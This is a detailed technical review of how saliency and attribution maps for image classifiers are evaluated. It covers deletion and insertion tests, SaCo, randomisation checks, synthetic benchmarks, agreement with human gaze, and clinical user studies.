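A deletion test has to replace the pixels it removes, because every pixel in an image must have a value. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 ImageNet images, using fills such as zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill for both a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a ViT.

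This happens even in a linear model. In the earlier example, one pixel has value 10 and weight 0.2, and another has value 0 and weight 5. Setting the first pixel to zero changes the class score by 2, while setting the second to zero changes nothing. Adding noise with an average of 0.5 changes the score by 0.1 for the first pixel and 2.5 for the second, so the order of importance reverses. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models, gradient times input is among the best methods with a zero fill, while plain gradients are among the best with added noise.

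A fill can also add features that the model treats as evidence for a class. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches and found that a ResNet-50 began to predict classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze", apparently because of the pattern of black squares. They then removed the patches ranked highest by each of four LIME maps: the ResNet's own, one from the same architecture trained from a different random initialization, one from a ViT and a random one. Predictions changed at about the same rate with all four, because the damage from masking hid any difference in the quality of the maps.

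More natural fills bring other problems. Picard and colleagues found that the fills that removed more information also made images less like the training data. Generating a plausible background can also fail. If a model recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generator replaces the snow with more snow, and the test wrongly shows that the snow didn't matter. Picard and colleagues instead optimised an image so that the model's last layer receives an input of zero. This gave a better trade-off, but each model needs a different fill, which makes models harder to compare.

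The choice of fill also affected results for state-space models. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP mostly disappeared when its designers blurred pixels instead of replacing them with the average colour.

### Removing tokens instead of pixels

A ViT can process an incomplete set of tokens, so a tester can drop a patch's token instead of filling in the patch. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small ViT, its predictions stayed related to the picture, and the test distinguished between the four maps. Dropping tokens according to the model's own map changed predictions fastest, followed by the map from its retrained twin, while the ResNet's map and the random one had little effect. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends dropping tokens for the same reason.

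A ViT trained only on complete images has never received a partial set of tokens, so a partial set could also be unfamiliar input. Jain and colleagues tested this by retraining the ResNet and the ViT with half the patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet handled missing patches much better, but the ViT behaved almost as before, which suggests that partial images had not affected the original ViT much.

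However, the ViT's robustness makes the test less sensitive. It often kept its prediction after losing large parts of the image, and a supervised ViT described earlier kept its accuracy with up to 70% of its patches masked. If accuracy barely changes, good and mediocre maps produce similar curves. Tracking the class score can reveal differences between maps before any prediction changes.

Dropping tokens is harder to interpret in a selective scan because removing one token also changes the weights of earlier tokens. In the three-token scan used earlier, token 1 has a weight of 0.45 in the last output. Dropping token 2 also removes its decay factor of 0.9, so token 1's weight rises to 0.5. Some of that change would occur whatever token 2 contained. In Vim, dropping a patch also changes which neighbouring patches the short convolution combines.

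### Insertion, order and the shape of the mask

Insertion starts from an image made entirely of fill and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Picard and colleagues found that its rankings depended much less on the choice of fill than deletion's did. But about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. A map could therefore score well on insertion by quickly making the image resemble the training data.

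The order of removal also matters, and papers use the same name for opposite orders. *DAVE* (2026) reports "pixel deletion" with the least important pixels removed first, so a higher area is better, whereas deletion usually removes the most important first and a lower area is better. Changing the order can also reverse a method's ranking. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that, on ViTs, integrated gradients did best on three measures that remove the most relevant pixels first and worst on the one that removes the least relevant first.

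Even the pattern of removed pixels can affect the result. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) obtained grid-like maps from the gradients at a ResNet-18's last layer. The maps located the right object no better than chance, yet deleting the pixels they marked made the model's confidence fall steeply. Anani and colleagues suggest that the grid pattern itself disrupted the predictions.

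Some methods now use these scores as a training target. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce maps by optimising a differentiable version of deletion and insertion. A good deletion score then shows that the training succeeded, so independent evidence of faithfulness has to come from a different test.

### Ranking and magnitude: SaCo

Cumulative deletion removes the lowest-ranked pixels only after all the others, so it can't isolate their effect. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a bird photograph and three maps, one of them random. With each map, removing the top 30% of pixels cut the ViT's confidence by more than 0.9, which left almost no confidence for later removals to reduce.

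Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient or SaCo, works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by their score in the map and divide them into K equal groups, usually ten.
2. Replace one group at a time with the image's average colour, and record how far the probability of the predicted class falls.
3. For every pair of groups, take the difference between their total scores. Count it as positive if the higher-scored group has at least as large an effect, and as negative otherwise.
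4. Add up these values and divide by the sum of their absolute sizes.

The result lies between −1 and 1. In the example with signals of 3, 3 and 1, suppose each map gives its patches scores of 3, 2 and 1 in ranked order, and the class score replaces the probability. The map that ranks the strong patches first gets (1 − 2 − 1)/4 = −0.5, and the map that ranks the weak patch first gets 1. SaCo therefore ranks the two maps in the opposite order from the deletion test, because it never removes the two redundant patches together.

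On three datasets, random maps scored close to zero on SaCo, while older measures sometimes placed them above published methods. SaCo's rank correlation with those measures was 0.18 to 0.22, compared with an average of 0.48 among the older measures. On ImageNet, last-layer attention scored 0.18 on SaCo. Adding gradients raised this to 0.38, a larger gain than combining all layers, which raised it to 0.25. Doing both gave 0.46.

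The number of groups affects the ranking, as these averages over three ViTs show:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention times gradient, all layers | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Relevance times gradient | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| ATTCAT, another attention-based method | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

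ATTCAT rises from sixth of ten methods with five groups to second with 20.

Wu and colleagues want a map's scores to reflect the size of each region's effect, but SaCo tests this only in part. It weights each ordering mistake by the difference between the two regions' scores. A map with no ordering mistakes gets 1 whether its scores are 3, 2 and 1 or 3, 2.9 and 2.8, so even a perfect result doesn't mean that a region with three times the score has three times the effect. SaCo also still fills regions with a colour.

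### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some attribution methods produce maps that look much like the output of an edge detector, which can draw a convincing outline of a bird without using a classifier. The paper introduced two tests to identify such methods.

One test replaces a trained model's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original. Another test trains a second model on the same images with shuffled labels. This model can only memorise the labels, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained model. In either test, a map that hardly changes cannot explain what the model learned.

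Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the maps kept their signs. The signed maps lost their correlation with the originals almost at once, but the absolute values still showed the shape of the bird.

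Adebayo and colleagues ran their randomisation test on convolutional and simpler networks. In a ViT, attention maps and rollout don't depend on the classification head, so randomising only the head leaves them unchanged even though every class score changes.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that maps of pure noise score nearly as well as possible on the randomisation test, because two noise maps don't resemble each other. They also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on this test but clearly beat gradient methods when they covered image regions with a blurred copy.

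One reason is that a partly randomised network still computes some of what it did before. If the untouched early layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the grass stays irrelevant whatever the later layers do, and a faithful map should still show that. Skip connections also carry content around a randomised layer. In a ResNet-34, class scores before and after randomising a layer remained clearly correlated. ViTs and Vim have skip connections in every layer, so the same caution applies to them.

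Whether a method passes can also depend on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained models to label each image by only one of them. The trained models' maps highlighted the object that determined the label and differed from the random model's maps, and guided backpropagation now passed too.

Failing the randomisation test in a suitable setting is good evidence against a method, but passing it is only weak evidence in the method's favour. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomisation greatly changed the maps of its patch-based model, and took this to suggest that the maps show what the model sees. The result supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the model's weights.

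### Images with known answers

Synthetic images let researchers remove an object part cleanly and know which parts could identify the class. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. Training also includes birds with missing parts, so removing a beak doesn't produce an unfamiliar image. For these birds, every species that matches the remaining parts counts as correct.

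To measure correctness, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, record how much the class score falls, and compute the rank correlation between these drops and the totals the map assigns to the parts. Other measures test whether the marked parts are enough to keep the prediction, whether the map marks parts that don't matter, and whether the map changes when the class does.

Across 24 combinations of model and method, the relevance-times-gradient method for ViTs had the second-highest overall score. The highest was for BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and then combines the results, which suits an explanation made of separate regions. Every method was weak on correctness. Maps tended to mark the right parts without reliably ranking them by importance.

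The measured effects count as "ground truth" only if a simplified model that treats each part separately is a good enough account of the real one, an assumption Hesse and colleagues state openly. This is doubtful because the dataset uses only 50 of 2,592 possible combinations of parts. Two or three parts may be enough to identify a species, so removing another may have little effect even if the model used it. Low correctness could therefore reflect redundancy as well as poor maps. The bird images are also much simpler than photographs, and Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images too.

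### Stability and certified maps

Stability tests make small changes to an image and measure how far the bright spots of the map move. If they move while the prediction stays the same, a user has little reason to trust either version of the map. This reasoning assumes that the model still uses the same evidence, which an unchanged prediction does not guarantee.

Anani and colleagues replaced spot checks with a guarantee for each pixel. They add noise to an image 100 times, compute a map for each copy and mark its top K% of pixels as important. If a pixel gets the same label in a large enough share of the copies (at least 75%, after a statistical correction), the method certifies that label, and otherwise it abstains. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.15 and a threshold of τ = 0.75, the guarantee covers every change to the image with a total size (Euclidean norm) below

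R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a photograph, a change of that size is less than 0.0003 per value. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and applies to the map built from noisy copies, not to the original one.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on five models, including ViT-B/16, although they did not run LRP or CAM on the ViT. Among the methods they did run on it, RISE had the best balance between the share of certified pixels and correct localisation. Certification does not measure faithfulness, however. The grid-like gradient maps of the ResNet-18 had very high certification rates but located objects no better than chance.

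### Thirteen methods on eight models

The broadest comparison is the August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues. They applied 13 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using the same 1,000 ImageNet images, and measured faithfulness, localisation, stability, concentration and computing time.

Many methods became popular because they worked well on convolutional networks, so the benchmark tested whether their rankings carry over to other models. For localisation, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between the ResNet and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, it was 0.17. The models also differ in size, so the differences in rankings may not be due to architecture alone.

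**Localisation.** The usual score counts how often the brightest pixel falls inside a box around the object. Since the boxes are large and central, a random pixel succeeds 61% of the time, and Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ reach 100% on some models. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the map's total lies on the object's exact outline:

| Model | Grad-CAM, brightest pixel in box | Grad-CAM, share on object | VarGrad, share on object |
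|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Random map | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Maps with a perfect box score had only 51% to 60% of their total value on the object. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five models.

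**Stability.** The benchmark recorded the largest change in each map over three slightly altered copies of the image. Rollout's nearly flat maps were the most stable on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, although they located objects little better than chance. A map that is the same for every image would be perfectly stable. Grad-CAM++, which weights locations using higher-order derivatives, scored 0.19 on the ResNet and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. A rerun on 100 images gave a median of about 2 and a worst case of 523, so a few extreme images dominate the average. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to division by a sum that can come close to zero when attention connects all the tokens. Grad-CAM scored 1.94 in the main run and 0.27 in the rerun, a difference they attribute to the software and the choice of layer.

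The main measure, faithfulness correlation, alters 224 random pixels in an image and records the change in the model's output. It repeats this 20 times per image, then correlates the output changes with the sum of the map's values over each set of pixels. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and no method ranked consistently higher across the eight models (p = 0.57).

The test's design partly explains this. Sets of 224 pixels cover less than half a percent of the image, so each change has little effect. A correlation based on 20 unrelated pairs has a standard deviation of about 0.23 by chance, and the scores for single images varied by about as much (0.22 to 0.25). Scoring also ignored the signs of the values in all maps, so evidence against the class counted as evidence for it. The result is a reason to distrust this version of the measure, but it doesn't show that all 13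 methods are equally faithful. A related measure that removes pixels in ranked order showed possible differences (p = 0.011), but these were no longer significant after correction for testing five measures.

LIME gave the most concentrated maps and RISE the most diffuse, but this partly reflects how coarse each method's regions are. SmoothGrad took 21 milliseconds per image, Grad-CAM took 27 and RISE took 670. Occlusion, which slides a covering patch over the image, took about 11 seconds.

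Nishankar and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a low-compute default for ViTs, except those with linear attention, and rollout only when stability matters more than locating objects accurately. The faithfulness measures couldn't distinguish between the methods, so this advice rests mostly on how well the maps locate objects, but a model may base its prediction on something else in the image.

### Lessons from breast MRI

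The breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues (September 2026), described earlier for its results on attention, also examined how the test itself affects the result. The data comprised 1,022 scans of single breasts, with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. A ViT processed each scan slice by slice, and a second transformer combined the slices. The study applied seven attribution methods and removed patches in 5% steps, in four different ways. Lower deletion areas are better:

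| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Scan's lowest intensity | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Blocked inside attention | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Gradient rollout combines attention with gradients across layers, and HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient. When patches were filled with black, every method did about as well as a random order. The black and white fill values lay outside the range of intensities in the test scans, and Poolpol and colleagues suggest that this unnatural input hid the differences between maps. Blocking patches inside the attention computation produced the clearest difference between the methods and the random order, and they recommend it because it removes a patch without introducing new pixel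 values.

Gradient rollout and Grad-CAM were the two best methods, but which one led depended on what replaced the removed parts of the image and which part of the curve was measured. Over the first 30% of removals, gradient rollout scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM 0.117, but the confidence intervals overlap, as they do for the other small differences between the two. The evidence that both methods beat a random removal order is much stronger than the evidence that either beats the other.

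Poolpol and colleagues also warn against ranking class-specific maps alongside maps that are the same for every class. When they averaged the gradient methods' maps over the three classes, the best method scored 0.403, hardly better than last-layer attention at 0.407 and rollout at 0.413. This suggests that much of the gradient methods' advantage came from their maps being class-specific. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients instead of positive ones, so the comparison changes two things at once.

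The maps' appearance was a poor guide to the test results. In the study's example of a malignant scan, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, although the methods' deletion scores differed widely. Poolpol and colleagues advise measuring a map's faithfulness before interpreting it clinically.

### What a result supports, and what to report

A good deletion score supports only the claim that, for this model and this way of removing patches, following the map's order lowers the output faster than the orders it was compared with. It doesn't show that the scores have the right proportions, or that each highlighted patch matters alone. A high SaCo score supports a claim about the effect of removing one group of patches at a time, but gives little information about redundant regions. Passing a randomisation test shows that the map depends on the weights, and passing a stability test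 shows that small changes don't alter it, but a map can pass both and still mark the wrong regions.

An explanation method that works on one task may fail on another. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for maps of models that detect AI-generated images, although several methods beat a random baseline on ordinary object classification. It also notes that papers on such detectors often show only a few example maps, too few to distinguish an informative map from one that always favours the same part of the image.

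For two studies to be comparable, each needs to report at least:

- the model, the layer and code that produced the map, and whether the map explains the predicted or the true class
- how patches were removed, with results for at least one other way of removing them
- the order and step size of removal, and whether the curve tracks accuracy, probability or the class score
- any smoothing, rescaling or removal of signs before the test
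- results for a random order and for a fixed bright spot in the centre, with uncertainty across images

If the ranking of two methods reverses when the replacement changes, it is fair to conclude that the test hasn't shown which is more faithful. Reporting only the more favourable setting would hide the reversal.

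## Human agreement and usefulness

A plausible map highlights what people expect to matter, while a faithful map highlights what the model used. People who judge maps by appearance can therefore reject a faithful map and accept a useless one. If a model recognises a class by its watermark, as MambaLRP suggested for Vim, a faithful map highlights the watermark instead of the object and looks like a failed explanation. A program that outlines the main object in every photograph without using the classifier produces maps that look right, even if the classifier relies on the background.

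Papers often treat an explanation's plausibility as evidence about the model. *Non-invasive anemia detection from conjunctiva and sclera images using vision transformer* (2025) presents attention maps that mostly mark the inner eyelid, and takes this as evidence that the model's predictions are reliable. But a ViT's attention map for an image is the same whether it is used to explain "anaemic" or "healthy", so it would look just as plausible if the model had drawn the wrong conclusion from the eyelid.

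### Comparing maps with human gaze

Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared attribution maps with eye-tracking recordings from three existing datasets:

- **Birds.** 25 people with no knowledge of ornithology studied photographs of two similar species, then had three seconds to decide which of the two a new photograph showed.
- **Chest X-rays.** One radiologist read 1,083 images. The models had to sort them into normal, pneumonia and heart failure.
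- **Faces.** 20 people looked freely at 120 faces for three seconds each, with no task. The models had to name the emotion.

The models had no access to the gaze data. Stefani and colleagues explained the ViT with the relevance-times-gradient method and Vim with MambaLRP, keeping only positive relevance. For a ResNet-50, they used Grad-CAM and two related methods, including Score-CAM, which uses the effect of masking the image instead of gradients.

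They rescaled every map and gaze recording to sum to one and compared them in several ways. Chi-square similarity measures overlap and runs from −1 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). Pearson correlation ignores the overall level and measures whether the map is brighter where people looked more. These are the test results:

| Images | Model and method | Accuracy | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
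|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 84.5% | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Birds | ViT | 87.6% | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Vim | 84.3% | −0.36 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 78.5% | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 78.5% | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| X-rays | ViT | 81.3% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Vim | 63.6% | 0.87 | −0.01 |
| Faces | ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 96.3% | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Faces | ViT | 97.9% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
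| Faces | Vim | 97.2% | −0.28 | −0.11 |

Vim's maps hardly matched human gaze, yet it classified birds about as accurately as the ResNet and emotions slightly more accurately, so poor agreement does not mean that a model is poor. The mismatch may come from the explanation method rather than from Vim, because each architecture was explained with a different method. On X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM on the same ResNet raised the overlap by 0.46, about twice the largest gap between Grad-CAM on the ResNet and the ViT's maps.

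Vim's overlap of 0.87 on X-rays is the highest in the table, but its correlation is zero. Stefani and colleagues conclude that the map correctly shows where to look but not how strongly. A nearly flat map would produce the same pattern. If gaze gives four regions shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a map with shares of 0.26, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.26 has an overlap of 0.80 and a correlation of exactly zero.

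Training may also have contributed. Stefani and colleagues trained only Vim's classifier and class token. When they trained the ViT the same way, its overlap on X-rays rose from 0.08 to 0.56, but its correlation fell from 0.16 to −0.04 and its accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%. They describe this as a gain in interpretability with a loss of accuracy, but the lower correlation makes the gain doubtful.

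The ViT's correlation of 0.60 on birds shows that its maps tend to mark the parts people look at when telling species apart. The ViT may still have used different features, since a person may look at the head for its shape while the model uses its colour. The program that outlines the main object would probably also do well, because people look at the bird. Disagreement is hard to interpret too. On faces, people looked mostly at the nose and eyes, while the ResNet's maps were brightest around the mouth and cheeks. But the mouth is a sensible place to look for a smile, and the viewers had not been asked to name an emotion.

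### Predicting answers and spotting mistakes

Usefulness is easier to judge when people use the maps for a task. If maps show what a model relies on, someone who studies a few of them should be able to predict the model's answers on new images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes such a test with 242 people and a convolutional network trained on a biased set of husky and wolf photographs. Participants studied five examples and then predicted the network's output for seven new images. One group saw attribution maps, one saw no maps, and one saw maps of visually striking regions, computed without using the network.

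The third group was included to check whether any map helps simply by making people pay more attention. Across these experiments, people made worse predictions with maps that ignored the classifier than with no map, so a plausible but unfaithful map can do harm.

Some evidence suggests that visual explanations help people spot mistakes. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about documents and shows a heatmap for the question and a box around the answer's location. Participants could reliably tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones and often find the correct answer from the explanation alone. But a box around a line of text is unusually easy to check, because the user can read the line.

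Saliency maps are harder to interpret on medical images. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool* (2022), radiologists described the areas of lung scans that a cancer-screening model had marked as relevant. The maps did not show what the model had found in each area, and the radiologists agreed on the main label for only 12% of the areas.

### Clinical decisions

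Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies with a total of 861 clinicians. Thirty-seven used attribution maps, but only two used attention maps, so the evidence mostly concerns older methods such as Grad-CAM. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it explicitly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Most studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians.

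Some of the improvement in decisions came from the AI's prediction and not from the map. In one of the stronger studies in the review, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In another, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM maps to read chest X-rays for COVID-19 during routine work, and did not change their diagnoses.

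In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers whether X-rays of arms and hands showed a pathology. Participants answered first from the image alone, then with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and finally with the AI's written diagnosis. The AI, a convolutional network, was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

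| Participants' accuracy | Image alone | With heatmap | With written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
| Pathology present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap barely changed overall accuracy and significantly lowered it on examinations with a pathology. One reason may be that participants saw the heatmap before they knew the AI's answer, so they couldn't tell whether a bright area was evidence for a fracture or for a healthy bone. Everyone saw the steps in the same order and there was no control group, so some of the changes may reflect a second look at the images. Many participants also viewed the images on a phone.

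The best evidence in favour of heatmaps comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), in which radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions with the help of AI predictions. One group also saw heatmaps, and its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy images) was 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for a separate group without them (95% interval for the difference: 1.1 to 8.3 points). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the difference came from healthy images, where accuracy must have been about 77% with heatmaps and 68% without. The heatmaps apparently helped radiologists dismiss false alarms.

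Studies without a separate comparison group can make explanations look more helpful. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports that three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% with Grad-CAM, but they had already read every scan once without the maps.

### Trust in wrong answers

A heatmap should ideally make people trust correct predictions more and incorrect ones less. Only six of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found mixed effects or none. In one study that found harm, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when the AI added details such as the tumour's location than when it gave only the simplest output. In the neurosurgeon study, 31% of the decision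 changes prompted by explanations were wrong.

In a mammography experiment, 92 radiologists largely followed the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023) reports a 78% chance of a correct diagnosis after radiologists consulted a correct suggestion, and a 72% chance of an incorrect diagnosis after they consulted an incorrect one. Radiologists who had a heatmap consulted it often, but their errors were not significantly larger or smaller than those of the other groups. As Ud Din and colleagues point out, the researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a faulty attribution method can't explain the result.

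Explanations don't always increase trust. Rainey and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in AI from 0 to 5, and the average fell by 0.7 over the study for both students and qualified radiographers. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) compared three types of explanation for cancer staging. One type let radiologists spot local errors, and their confidence in the AI fell when they did. Trust seems to depend only slightly on whether an explanation agrees with the user's own reasoning. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) compared the skin features that clinicians chose with those the AI gave for the same diagnosis, and found a correlation of 0.087 between this overlap and trust.

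Even an explanation that correctly exposes a fault may not help. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure, and gave half of them image-based explanations along with the AI's predictions. Some of the models were deliberately biased, and their explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). The biased models still seriously lowered the clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did not restore it.

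### Confirming a suspected spurious cue

A clinician with one patient and little time would struggle to notice that a model relies on bone density. A developer can compare maps from hundreds of images before anyone uses the model, and may see the same irrelevant mark highlighted repeatedly. Maps suit this task because nobody can list every possible spurious cue in advance, and a map takes little compute. An implausible map is especially useful because it gives the developer something to test, and it doesn't have to be perfectly faithful as long as the developer runs the test.

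That test is necessary because a bright region has several possible explanations. The model may use the watermark's text, its contrast or the plain corner behind it. The patch's token may instead hold information about the whole image. To find out, the developer has to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes:

1. State the suspicion precisely, for example "this watermark raises the score for 'crate'".
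2. Erase the watermark from images that have it, fill the gap with matching background, and record how far the "crate" score falls.
3. Make an edit of the same size and kind elsewhere in each image, as a control.
4. Add the watermark to images of other classes and record whether their "crate" scores rise.
5. Repeat this on many new images, including some whose maps did not mark the watermark, and count how many predictions change.

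If erasing the watermark lowers the "crate" score by 3 on average and the control edit lowers it by 0.5, the watermark has an effect of about 2.5 beyond the damage that any such edit does. If both edits lower the score by 3, the test provides no evidence that the watermark itself affects the score.

If erasing the watermark has no effect, the map may be wrong, or another cue may be enough on its own. For example, the watermarked images may all have a white background that also signals "crate". Adding the watermark to images with other backgrounds can distinguish between these explanations. If their "crate" scores rise, the model responds to the watermark.

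Changing a single cue can give a very clear result. When Jiang and colleagues painted over the words written on objects, most of CLIP's mistakes disappeared. Other cues are much harder to change in isolation. Low bone density affects every bone in an X-ray, and an edited image may differ from the original in other ways that the model can detect. A developer can instead compare the model's predictions for real patients with similar lungs but different bone density, although those patients may also differ in age or other ways.
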